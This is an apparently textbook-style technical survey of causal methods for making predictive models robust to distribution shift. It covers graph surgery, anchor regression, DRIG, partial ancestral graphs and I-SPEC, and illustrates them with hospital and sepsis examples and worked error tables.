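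The experiment used records from 278,947 emergency department encounters at one hospital over four years. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, occurred in 2.3% of them. The models predicted sepsis from age, gender, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, and blood lactate level. Doctors had not ordered the lactate test in 89% of encounters, so whether they ordered it was also a feature. Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed that ordering depends on sepsis, age, and gender, and that the influence of sepsis on ordering varies between hospitals.

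They simulated 100 ordering policies by changing the strength of that influence and reweighting the test records to match. At one extreme, doctors ordered the test much more often for patients with sepsis. At the other, they ordered it much more often for patients without. All four models were logistic regressions:

- ordinary training on all the features;
- a stable feature set, which left out lactate and the ordering of the test;
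- surgery, which weighted the records by the inverse probability of the ordering decision;
- the alternating method, starting from the surgery model.

All three stable models beat ordinary training on the Brier score when patients with sepsis were less likely than others to get the test, or only slightly more likely. The alternating method had the lowest worst-case Brier score, and its score hardly changed across policies. It also had the best worst-case performance in another experiment that changed every influence on test ordering at once.

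However, the alternating method's worst case was only slightly better than surgery's. Surgery also improved noticeably at hospitals where doctors ordered more tests for patients with sepsis, while the alternating method did not. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that surgery might be preferable on average. The alternating method did worse than surgery on log loss, which fits the theory, because it had been trained against the worst case for the Brier score.

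Real hospitals probably differ in more ways than the simulated ones did. The shifts affected only the mechanism that the graph marked as unstable, and every test record came from the same hospital. The experiment therefore compares the methods when the graph is right, and it suggests that a modeller gains little in the worst case by replacing surgery with the harder method. How much that gain matters depends on whether doctors would ever follow the policies under which surgery does badly.

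### Choosing among the surgery rules

When surgery yields several rules, the original procedure keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* instead looks for the one with the smallest worst-case risk. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the target's mechanism does not change.

Using all the non-mutable features keeps all the stable information, and the paper proves that this choice is minimax under a condition on the graph. The condition is that the target doesn't directly affect any non-mutable variable that lies downstream of a mutable variable it also directly affects. In the lung-damage example, sick leave is mutable and lost wages lie downstream of it. The condition holds if lung damage reduces wages only through sick leave, and fails if it also reduces them directly.

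When the condition fails, extra stable information can increase the worst-case risk. The paper's counterexample has the same graph as the example with the two illnesses. In medical terms, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a clinic's policy determines whether a patient gets a test that is 99.9% accurate or one that gives a random result. The graph surgery predictor assigns a probability of 50% after a positive result on the accurate test, almost zero after a negative one, and 0.1% after either result on the random test. Another predictor ignores the result and assigns everyone 0.1%.

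Among a million patients, the squared errors of the alternative, which ignores the test, add up to about 999 at any clinic. The surgery predictor's errors total only about 500 at a clinic that uses the good test for everyone. But they total about 1,248 at a clinic that gives the good test only to healthy people and the worthless test only to sick ones, because the predictor misses every sick patient and raises false alarms about some of the healthy ones. A modeller using the minimax criterion would therefore ignore the test, although using it halves the error under a sensible policy. No real clinic could reliably follow the policy that produces the worst case, because it would have to know who was sick before testing them.

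The perverse policy illustrates the paper's main theorem, that a rule's worst-case risk always occurs when each mutable variable is a deterministic function of its causes. This holds because an average loss over several values can never exceed the loss at the worst of them. The modeller can therefore estimate the worst case by training a neural network to choose the values of the mutable variables that maximize the risk. The method repeats this for the candidate feature sets and keeps the one with the smallest estimated worst-case risk.

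To save time, the method groups sets that must give the same prediction rule according to d-separation, and tests one from each group. In an application to Alzheimer's disease, this reduced the number of sets to test from about 33.5 million to 25,307, and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

The task there was to predict a score of how well patients cope with everyday activities, mostly from brain region volumes. The environments were seven age groups with 757 records in total. The method learned the graph from four groups and predicted for the other three. The table gives the largest mean squared error in any test group, averaged over three random choices of training groups, next to the results for simulated data in which the condition on the graph fails.

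| Method | Alzheimer's data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.40 | 1.86 |
| Surgery, set chosen by validation loss | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Surgery, set chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.89 | 1.08 |

In both cases, the sets with the lowest validation loss, which would usually be chosen, tended to have the highest worst-case errors. The improvement was clear on the Alzheimer's data but small in the simulation. The Alzheimer's result rests on only three test groups at a time, and one of the seven groups had just 27 records.

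This method compares only surgery rules with each other. In the example with the two illnesses, it would choose surgery's 33% rule, with a worst-case error of 0.222, over the 50% rule, with a worst-case error of 0.250. The minimax rule, which has a worst-case error of 0.172, is not among its candidates.

### What the training data cannot settle

Christiansen and colleagues prove that a minimax rule that differs from the causal function does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case if the real interventions are among those the modeller allowed for. If they are not, the minimax rule can do worse.

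Suppose that doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so that the dose equals severity plus noise, each with variance 1, and that severity adds to the outcome. The causal function's mean squared error is 1 everywhere. Ordinary regression uses the dose as a sign of severity and has an error of 0.5 at the training hospital. If doses at another hospital also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance v, the regression's error there is 0.5 + 0.25v, so the causal function has the lower error once v exceeds 2. Christiansen and colleagues show that if a rule has a smaller worst-case risk than the causal function, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of ξ in any environment.

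Sometimes the training data cannot identify a rule that is even close to minimax. Christiansen and colleagues construct a case in which new environments set the feature directly from the hidden cause, as if a hospital began to base doses on an unrecorded measure of severity. Many models fit the training data equally well but imply different relationships between dose and outcome under the new policy. The worst-case risk of any linear rule other than the causal function can then exceed the best possible one by an arbitrarily large amount. Their positive results therefore cover interventions that either cut the link between the hidden cause and the features or leave it as it was in training, for example by adding a fixed amount to every dose.

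Another limit concerns values that never occur in the training data. If a new hospital uses higher doses than any on record, two causal functions can match at every recorded dose and differ at the new ones. The modeller then has to assume that the function's behaviour within the recorded range determines its behaviour beyond it. Christiansen and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary when the set of possible functions is flexible. Their method, NILE, assumes that the function continues in a straight line. The lung-damage example relies on the same assumption, because the model that uses years of dusty work keeps its error of 1 in a town where people have worked in dust for 10 units longer only if each extra unit does the same damage as the last.

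## What is gained by assuming that the changes are limited in size?

The minimax results for surgery and stable feature sets allow a marked mechanism to change in any way. Real changes are often more limited. Hospitals differ in how they prescribe, but few do the opposite of one another. If a modeller can bound how much a mechanism might change, it may be better to keep a feature that every stable rule has to discard.

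Suppose the target Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the only feature is X = θY + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The strength θ of the link from Y to X is 1 in training but may differ elsewhere. A stable model can't use X, so it predicts 0 for everyone. Predicting bX gives a mean squared error of (1 − bθ)² + b², and ordinary training picks b = 0.5.

| Rule | θ = 1.5 | θ = 1 (training) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
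|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4X | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 2.12 |
| 0.5X (ordinary training) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

If θ always stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the rule with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4X. Its worst-case error is 0.80, compared with 0.8125 for the ordinary rule and 1.00 for ignoring X. Nearly all of the gain comes from keeping X rather than from adjusting the rule.

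If θ may reach 0, the minimax choice is to ignore X, because at θ = 0 the feature is pure noise and any use of it adds error. Full invariance is therefore worthwhile when the link could vanish or reverse. An upper limit on θ matters much less. If θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10, the rule 0.19X would still have a worst-case error of only 0.85. The ordinary rule also beats ignoring X when θ is between about 0.27 and 3.73, so a modeller who is sure of the link's direction and some minimum strength already has a good reason to keep the feature.

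### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for linear models that lets the modeller set the size of the shifts to plan for. It needs a variable A, the anchor, that accounts for some of the differences in the data and is not influenced by the other variables. The anchor could be the hospital, the day or the laboratory batch.

When the anchor is a label for environments, each record's prediction error R = Y − bX has two parts: the average error in its environment, E[R | A], and the record's deviation from that average. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

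E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ · E[(E[R | A])²]

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. Raising γ increases the penalty on rules that predict too high at one hospital and too low at another.

The penalty has an exact meaning if the data come from linear equations in which the anchor adds some amount to the features, the target or the hidden variables. Let M be the matrix that turns the anchor's value into those amounts, and suppose that a new environment adds a different vector of shifts, v. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised error above equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts with

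vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The sign ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The rule is therefore minimax for shifts in the directions where the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the typical size. With γ = 4, it protects against shifts up to twice the typical size. It gives no extra protection in directions where the anchor never moved them.

One of their examples fits two hospitals that prescribe a drug at different doses. One gives one unit more than the average and the other one unit less (A = ±1). Doctors at both give more to sicker patients, and nobody records the severity H. The dose is X = A + H + noise, and the outcome is Y = X + 2H + noise, with variance 1 for H and for each noise term. At a new hospital, the shift in dose may be larger. Their equations give these mean squared errors:

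| Rule | Coefficient of dose | No shift | Shift of 1 (as in training) | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| γ → ∞ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 0, the method ignores the differences between environments and fits only the variation within them. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation in dose that comes from the anchor. That variation is unrelated to severity, so the regression recovers the true effect of the dose, which is 1. This causal rule has the same error at every hospital, but its error is lower than that of the rule with γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5 times its size in training.

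The constant error in the last row also depends on the kind of shift. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), which follows a similar path of linear models towards the causal coefficients, obtains it only for linear equations with additive shifts. For example, even the causal rule's error would be higher at hospitals where outcomes were noisier.

Instrumental variables regression gives the causal effect only if the anchor affects the target through the features alone. Anchor regression doesn't need that condition for its guarantee, so it also covers shifts in the target and in hidden causes, where there may be no stable feature set. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden cause instead of the feature. A rule that uses the true causal effect then does worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression at every size of shift.

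Anchor regression cannot help with the change in θ from the start of this section. Changing θ leaves the average of X at zero in every environment, so the environments' average errors are all zero and the penalty is zero. The method then returns the ordinary rule for any γ.

### When nobody recorded the variable that shifts

The training data often contain only a rough proxy for the anchor, such as a postcode in place of a patient's social circumstances. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when the modeller uses that proxy.

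A noisy proxy shrinks the protected set. If only half of the proxy's variance comes from the anchor, the rule with γ = 5 protects against shifts up to 1.7 times the typical size in training, not 2.2. The modeller could compensate with a larger γ if the share were known, but the distribution of the features, target and proxy does not determine that share. In simulations, guessing it wrong made the estimated worst case too high or too low.

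With two proxies for the anchor whose noise is independent, the modeller can recover the original guarantee. Any covariance between the proxies must then come from the anchor, and Oberst and colleagues use it to rebuild the correct penalty. Both proxies must respond to every way in which the anchor can vary. If the anchor includes income and smoking but the proxies measure only income, the method gives no protection against a shift in smoking.

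Full invariance needs only one noisy proxy for the anchor. With enough data, that proxy can show whether a rule's errors are unrelated to the anchor, because noise cannot hide whether a relationship exists. The noise matters only when the modeller wants protection against changes up to a definite size.

Oberst and colleagues tested the method on hourly air-pollution readings from five Chinese cities. For each city and season, they trained on the other three seasons, giving 20 test cases. Temperature served as the proxy during training and was unavailable for prediction. They chose the penalty strength by cross-validation, holding out one training season at a time and checking which setting predicted it best.

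In 11 of the 20 cases, cross-validation chose no penalty, which gives ordinary regression. In the other nine, it chose the largest available value, γ = 41, which corresponds to shifts 6.4 times as large as those in training. In those nine cases, the method's average error was 0.531, compared with 0.537 for ordinary regression, and its error was lower in six. Averaged over all 20 cases, the method reduced error by about 0.003. The two-proxy version, which used copies of temperature with a little added noise, did no better than the version with a single noisy copy.

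A variant called targeted anchor regression did somewhat better. The modeller supplies the anchor's expected average and spread in the new environment, and the method centres the protected set there instead of on the training data. Given the temperature statistics of the held-out season, its error in the nine cases was 0.525. It beat ordinary regression in eight of them and was worse by 0.001 in the ninth. The season's temperature would be available from a weather service, but few other shifts are as easy to look up in advance.

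### Changes in spread as well as in average

Anchor regression learns only from differences between the environments' averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed a method called DRIG that also uses differences in variance. Its objective is the error in the environment where the model does best, plus γ times the average amount by which the errors in the other environments exceed it. This is ordinary regression on that environment alone when γ = 0, and on the pooled data when γ = 1.

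In one of their examples, a training environment adds a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to a feature. Anchor regression uses only the mean. With γ = 5, their formulas imply that anchor regression protects against shifts with a mean square of up to about 1.1, and DRIG up to about 3.1. The difference grows with the number of features. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can do so in every direction if the second environment disturbed all the variables.

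The basic guarantee requires a reference environment whose disturbances are no larger than those in any other environment, though Shen and colleagues also prove a version under a weaker condition.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in human cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data had 11,485 records from undisturbed cells and ten smaller sets in which researchers had altered one of the ten genes. In each test environment, researchers had altered a gene outside these ten. As γ rose, DRIG's worst error across 50 test environments fell, and it levelled off once γ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression improved in the same way but generally did worse. The comparison favours robust methods, because Shen and colleagues picked the 50 environments, out of hundreds, where regression on undisturbed cells did worst.

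Their other dataset had 784 intensive-care patients from four regions of the United States. The models predicted a patient's average heart rate on the third day after admission and were tested on 67 patients at a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than ordinary regression, while anchor regression gave no improvement. This is modest evidence, because the test was small and covered only one hospital.

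### Stress-testing a finished model

A limit on the size of shifts is also useful for checking a model that already exists. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, look for the small change in a mechanism that would do a given model the most harm, using only training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the mechanisms that may change, and estimate them from the training data.
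2. Describe each change with a few numbers δ, where δ = 0 means no change.
3. Estimate the slope and curvature of the model's average loss at δ = 0.
4. Use these to find the δ within a chosen limit that gives the highest loss.

The modeller can estimate the slope without simulating a new environment. When δ is a plain shift, the slope is the average covariance between the model's loss and the variable whose mechanism changes, given that variable's causes. If the model's errors are larger for patients who get a test than for similar patients who don't, more testing will increase the average error.

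The change in θ fits this scheme if the noise follows a normal distribution. Let θ = 1 + δ. The loss of the ordinary rule is then 0.5 − 0.5δ + 0.25δ², and its worst case for δ between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.8125, as before. The calculation is exact here because the loss is quadratic in δ, but in general it is an approximation that gets worse as the shift grows. The alternative is to reweight the training records for each candidate environment, which has the usual problem of large weights and makes the worst candidate hard to find.

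Thams and colleagues' main example is a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a test. In training, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. With no limit on how testing can change, the worst policy for the model tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would adopt. Thams and colleagues shift the log-odds of testing for all patients in the same direction, by up to 2. At the lower end, doctors test about 5% of healthy patients and 27% of sick ones, and at the upper end about 73% and 95%. They found that cutting testing hurts the model more than increasing it.

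More general limits can still allow unrealistic changes. One common approach looks for the 20% of cases where the predictor does worst, because the new environment might consist of them. Thams and colleagues show that in the testing example this again means testing all the healthy patients and none of the sick.

They also tested a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated photographs of faces. The shifts changed, in 31 separate ways, how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick went with age and gender. With the overall size of the shift limited to 2, accuracy fell from 91.2% to an average of 87.4% under the worst shift that the quadratic method found. The predicted figure was 86.3%. A search by reweighting found a less harmful shift, under which accuracy was 88.9%, but the estimate was 82.1%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much as a typical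 shift found by the quadratic method.

Raising the limit from 2 to 8 increased the average drop in accuracy from about 4 to 23 percentage points. Whether this classifier counts as robust therefore depends mostly on the limit the modeller chooses.

### Should the modeller trust a limit?

Most researchers who work on limited shifts consider unlimited ones unrealistic. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are rarely arbitrarily large and that exact invariance reduces accuracy on ordinary and moderately changed data. Oberst and colleagues think that full invariance may be undesirable even when achievable. The perverse testing policy is a good argument for their view, because a model built to survive it must discard information that would help at every real hospital.

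The argument for planning for arbitrary change is that nobody may know the limit. Shen and colleagues accept that without data from the deployment environment, the user has to choose γ from knowledge of the field. A company that sells a sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals knows little about how each one orders tests. If its limit is too low, the guarantee does not cover hospitals where the change exceeds it. A modeller who trusts the range from 0.5 to 1.5 and uses 0.4X where the link has reversed gets an error of 2.12, more than twice the error of ignoring X. Thams and colleagues similarly warn that a reassuring worst case from their own method is misleading if the chosen shifts leave out the ones that happen.

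Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a rule by its average error. Suppose θ is −1 at a share p of hospitals and 1 at the rest. The ordinary rule's average error is then 0.5 + 2p, which is lower than the error of ignoring X when p is below 25%. A health service that wants the lowest average error across its hospitals should therefore keep X even if the link reverses at one hospital in ten. A regulator might still reject the rule, because patients at that hospital gain nothing from good predictions elsewhere.

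The choice also depends on the kind of mechanism and can differ across the graph. A tumour that causes pain in one city will cause pain in the next, so it is reasonable to assume that the strength of this link varies within limits. That assumption is less safe for links that depend on people's decisions. In the pneumonia example, the link between asthma and survival could reverse at a hospital with a different admission policy. A sensible default would be to assume limited changes in biological links and arbitrary changes in policy links, although changes in measuring equipment can violate the first assumption.

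### Choosing the limit from data

Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest choosing the γ that minimises a high quantile of the error across environments, such as the 90th percentile, estimated by holding out whole environments in turn. If all the variables follow a normal distribution, a formula gives γ = 2.7 for the 90th percentile and 3.8 for the 95th, but they advise against using the formula on real data.

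They tried this on the bike-rental data that Subbaswamy and colleagues also used, treating each day as an environment. For the 90th percentile of the daily error, the best γ was about 2, which reduced that error by 10% compared with ordinary regression. For the 5th percentile, which reflects the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. Plain cross-validation on the average error, as in the pollution study, would not have revealed this trade-off.

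Any such procedure assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments about as much as the training environments differ from each other. The pollution results suggest that a handful of environments is too few to estimate the size of these differences, since cross-validation jumped between the smallest and largest settings.

Data from the deployment environment are more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues give the example of a new hospital that gets its intensive-care patients' intake records immediately but has to wait two days for their outcomes. An extension of DRIG uses the records without outcomes, plus the few with outcomes, to set the size of the shifts and the weight on each training environment. On the gene data, this extension beat the versions that used only training data. A more flexible extension also beat a regression fitted only to the deployment records,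 including those without outcomes, though its advantage shrank as the number of records with outcomes grew.

Records without outcomes may not be enough to tell how large a predictor's error will be in a new environment. In the example with θ, the variance of X is θ² + 1, so a modeller who sees only X can work out the size of θ but not its sign. The readings look the same at θ = 1 and θ = −1, but the ordinary rule's error is 0.5 at θ = 1 and 2.5 at θ = −1.

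A few labelled cases would be enough to choose between the candidate rules. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear models, large changes in the mechanisms produce large differences in error between the rules, so it takes fewer labelled cases to tell them apart. The number needed also depends on how the modeller compares the rules. With 100 labelled cases, leaving constants aside, Kostin and colleagues' procedure can find the better of two rules if their errors differ by 0.01, while simple validation may need a difference of 0.1.

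## What can be guaranteed when the causal graph is only partly known?

Surgery, the minimax results and the graph-based searches for stable feature sets all require a causal graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues list a known graph as one of the two requirements of their three-level hierarchy. A doctor can probably draw one for four variables, but an intensive-care record has dozens, and few people could say for every pair whether one variable affects the other and whether a hidden cause links them. The modeller can try to learn the graph from the records, but they usually determine only part of it.

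### What independence tests leave open

Many methods for learning a graph test which variables are independent given which others, and keep the graphs whose d-separations match. They assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

Even with unlimited records, several graphs usually fit the data. If a drug's dose and a patient's fever are associated, the dose may affect the fever, the fever may affect the dose, or the severity of the illness may drive both. These graphs imply no independences between dose and fever, so independence tests can't distinguish them. Measuring a third variable only sometimes helps. The chain K → T → C, the reversed chain and the fork K ← T → C all imply that K and C are independent given T, so they belong to the same Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same independences. The collider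 K → T ← C implies a different pattern of independences, so tests can distinguish it from the other three.

In the lung-damage example, suppose the health service has records from only one town. Independence tests show that years of dusty work (W), the breathing test (M) and sick leave (L) are related to one another but become independent once lung damage (Y) is known. If there are no hidden common causes, four graphs fit these results. The modeller knows that the mechanisms of W and L vary between towns, and can work out the largest stable set in each graph.

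| Graph | Largest stable set |
|---|---|
| W → Y, Y → M, Y → L (the true one) | {W, M} |
| Y → W, Y → M, Y → L | {M} |
| M → Y, Y → W, Y → L | {M} |
| L → Y, Y → W, Y → M | {L, M} |

No feature set is stable in all four graphs, because a stable set must include W in the first graph and leave it out in the others.

A modeller can demand stability in every graph of the class. This gives a firm guarantee, but here no feature set qualifies, not even the empty set. Alternatively, the modeller can keep all the candidates, {W, M}, {M} and {L, M}, and look for further information to choose between them. Common sense is enough to rule out two of the graphs, since neither a breathing test nor a day of sick leave damages anyone's lungs. The second graph is harder to rule out, because people with damaged lungs may leave dusty jobs early.

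### Drawing the undecided parts

An equivalence class can have many members, especially when hidden causes are allowed, so researchers summarise it in one drawing called a partial ancestral graph (PAG). Each line has a mark at both ends. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end in any member of the class. A tail means that it causes the other variable, perhaps indirectly, in every member. A small circle means that it does so in some members but not in others. The PAG for the single town has a circle at both ends of every line.

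Records from several towns can remove the circles. The modeller pools them and adds the town as a variable E, with the constraint that nothing in a person's record affects which town they live in. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The town and lung damage are independent given years of dusty work, so W cannot be a collider between them.
2. The link between E and W points into W. The link between W and Y must therefore point away from W, which gives W → Y.
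3. A hidden common cause of W and Y would also make W a collider, on the path E → W ↔ Y, so there is none.
4. W and M are independent given Y, so Y is not a collider between them, and the arrow runs Y → M. A similar test that also takes account of the town gives Y → L.

An arrow that passes the check in step 3 is called a visible edge. Visible edges are valuable because they rule out a hidden common cause of the two variables they connect, and such a cause makes conditioning on a mutable variable dangerous.

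In this example the town label settles the direction of every arrow between the original variables. If all the towns had the same sick-leave rules, the graph would lose only its link from the town to sick leave. The modeller would then have to use their own knowledge to mark sick leave as mutable.

### From pooled records to a surgery rule

Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, turned this idea into a complete procedure for graph surgery without a drawn graph:

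1. Pool the training datasets and add a label for the environment.
2. Learn the PAG with an algorithm called FCI, which uses independence tests to decide which variables to join and then applies a set of rules to orient the lines.
3. Choose the mutable variables. The PAG suggests them, because it shows which variables the environment label might affect directly. The user can protect against all of these shifts or only some.
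4. For each set of features Z, consider the surgery distribution P(Y | Z, do(M)), where M here stands for the mutable variables. Check whether it equals an ordinary conditional distribution in every graph of the class.
5. If it does not, try CIDP, an extension of the ID algorithm to PAGs, which returns a formula only if the formula is valid for every graph in the class.
6. Fit the rules found in this way and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.

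Subbaswamy and Saria prove that, given a correct PAG, every rule the procedure returns is stable. Surgery removes the arrows into the mutable variables no matter which graph in the class is the true one.

In the aspirin example, the modeller can use the surgery rule P(T) · P(C | T, A) without knowing the full causal graph. Suppose the modeller pools records from hospitals that differ only in how they prescribe aspirin. The tests show that cancer and aspirin both affect chest pain, but not why cancer and aspirin are associated. Doctors may prescribe aspirin in response to the cancer itself, or smoking may cause both cancer and aspirin use. The rule is correct in either case.

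The procedure finds every stable feature set that a search across the same datasets would find, and also stable rules, like this one, that are not feature sets. But when Subbaswamy and Saria wrote, nobody had proved CIDP complete, so a stable rule may exist even if the procedure finds none. Their search also goes through every subset of the features. The procedure still works with only one training environment, but the choice of mutable variables then rests entirely on prior knowledge.

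### The intensive-care test

Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC on 24,787 intensive-care patients, with 16,608 at hospital 1, 5,621 at hospital 2 and 2,558 at hospital 3. The task was to predict death using data on the first 24 hours. The 17 real features were age, the type of admission, three chronic diseases and the worst values of 12 physiological measurements. Subbaswamy and Saria added one simulated feature, whether staff took the laboratory measurements in the morning or at night. Morning measurements were associated with a higher risk of death at hospital 1. Timing was unrelated to risk at hospital 2, and night measurements were associated with a higher risk at hospital 3.

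In the learned PAG, the hospital label had a possible direct effect on 12 variables. The PAG linked death to age as a cause and to nine other variables through hidden common causes. For example, an acute kidney condition could explain the link between death and blood bicarbonate levels.

The three models in the table are logistic regressions trained at hospital 1. The figures are median AUROCs over 100 random splits of the data.

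| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against all 12 detected shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against shifts in admission type and lab timing | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The model that protected against everything that seemed to differ was stable, but it used only seven features and performed worst of the three at every hospital, including the one where the planted association had reversed. The model that protected against two chosen shifts used 13 features, and its performance held up well.

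Subbaswamy and Saria justify not protecting the model against shifts in the physiological variables by arguing that these shifts may reflect real clinical differences, such as different treatments, and that predictions ought to respond to them. This argument is weak, because a model trained at hospital 1 still applies hospital 1's rule at hospital 3, without learning how hospital 3 treats its patients. A better justification is that the model that kept the physiological variables did much better at the other two hospitals than the model that guarded against shifts in them, as the table shows.

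The gain over ordinary training was only 0.01 and 0.02 at the new hospitals, against a loss of 0.05 at the first. The experimenters had also introduced the harmful shift themselves. They learned the PAG from pooled data from all three hospitals, so hospitals 2 and 3 were not entirely new to the procedure. A developer selling a model to a hospital with no data on file would have to learn the graph without that hospital's data.

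The clearer benefit was more consistent risk rankings. Subbaswamy and Saria trained each kind of model at different hospitals and compared how the versions ranked the same patients. The median rank correlation was 0.82 for ordinary training, 0.86 for the model protected against two shifts and 0.90 for the model protected against all of them. With ordinary training, the correlation fell as low as 0.34 in some runs.

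### Proving that a set is stable without drawing the graph

To check one feature set, the modeller needs to know only whether it separates the target from the environment, and many undecided arrows don't affect this. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues use this fact to avoid reconstructing the graph in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2018).

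Their setting differs from I-SPEC's in that the modeller has the features from the deployment environment, but not the target. The modeller can't test a feature set directly, because testing whether lung damage depends on the town, given the features, requires lung damage data from both towns. The modeller instead has to infer the result from other tests and some assumptions. The main assumptions are that faithfulness holds, that the environment does not directly affect the target, and that any independence involving the target in the training environments also holds in the deployment environment.

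Suppose the health service has several years of records from one town, where the amount of dusty work varied from year to year. Tests on these records show that lung damage is associated with the calendar year, that this association disappears given years of dusty work, and that sick leave is independent of the calendar year given lung damage. The service now wants to predict lung damage in a second town.

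The second result rules out a hidden common cause of dusty work and lung damage, since conditioning on dusty work would then make the calendar year and lung damage dependent. The third result rules out sick leave as a cause of lung damage, and also a hidden common cause of the two. In either case lung damage would be a collider, and conditioning on it would make sick leave and the calendar year dependent. The new town can therefore affect lung damage only through dusty work, and {W} is stable. This holds in every graph that fits the three results, so there is no need to list those graphs.

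Magliacane and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning with a theorem prover. Their program ranks the feature sets by how well they predict in the training data, then uses the prover to check in that order whether each set is stable. The prover may prove that a set is stable, disprove it or do neither. The program uses the first set proved stable, and makes no prediction if there is none.

This is more cautious than searching across datasets, which failed in the earlier case where the training towns had the same sick-leave rules. Here the unlabelled records from the new town would show that sick leave had changed there.

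On 200 simulated systems with three variables each, the program gave an answer for 121. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the shift, but it seemed to do worse when the shift was small. For a test on real data, Magliacane and colleagues built 1,000 small prediction problems from blood measurements of mice with single genes switched off, with about ten mice for each altered gene. The program gave no answer in 170 cases and did about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest, so this test gives no evidence that the method helps on real data. The program could also handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

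### Hidden causes that show up as joint shifts

Changes between environments can reveal whether a hidden variable links two recorded ones, which a PAG often leaves open. In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) assume that mechanisms change rarely and independently of one another. If the mechanisms of two variables keep changing in the same environments, a hidden variable probably affects both.

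In the aspirin example, the mechanisms of cancer and aspirin both change when the unrecorded share of smokers changes. Selection, where the records include only some of the cases, has a different effect. If a hospital admits only people above some level of severity and then raises the threshold, the distributions of severity and everything that influences it, such as age, change among its patients. A hidden common cause shifts only the variables it directly affects, but a change in selection also shifts all the causes of the variables selected on.

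The STRUBI algorithm tests whether each variable's mechanism differs between each pair of environments, and groups the variables whose mechanisms tend to change together. It then combines the group with all of its direct and indirect causes. If the group makes up at least 60% of this combined set, the algorithm reports selection. Otherwise, it reports a hidden common cause.

Nanavati and colleagues tested STRUBI on measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells. When they deleted one protein from the data, STRUBI correctly detected a hidden common cause. It found three of the four variables that the protein directly affects, but also included two further downstream. When they kept only the records with high values of that protein and then deleted it, STRUBI correctly detected selection and found six of the protein's eight causes.

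STRUBI refines a causal graph given as input, so it doesn't replace learning one. In simulations, it worked about as well with a learned graph as with the true one. But these simulations had twice as many environments as recorded variables, which few hospital groups could match. The theory also covers only one hidden variable at a time.

### Bounds where the data give no single answer

Sometimes the records and the partial graph don't determine how a rule will perform after a shift. The modeller can still work out the range of possible performance, much as the probability for the cancer patient on aspirin in the earlier example could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

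Suppose a hospital predicts a side-effect score from the dose of a drug. In its records, each extra unit of dose goes with one extra point on the score. Some of this may be because doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who would have higher scores anyway. Assuming that the drug does not lower the score, its true effect β is somewhere between 0 and 1 point per unit, and the records cannot say where. Let the dose have variance 2 at this hospital and the errors of ordinary regression have variance 0.5. At a new hospital, the doses also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 4. A rule that predicts b points per unit of dose then has the mean squared error

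0.5 + 2(1 − b)² + 4(β − b)²

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| b = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| b = 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The causal rule b = β cannot be used because β is unknown. Choosing b = 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case error, and the modeller can then guarantee an error of at most 2.0 at hospitals of this kind.

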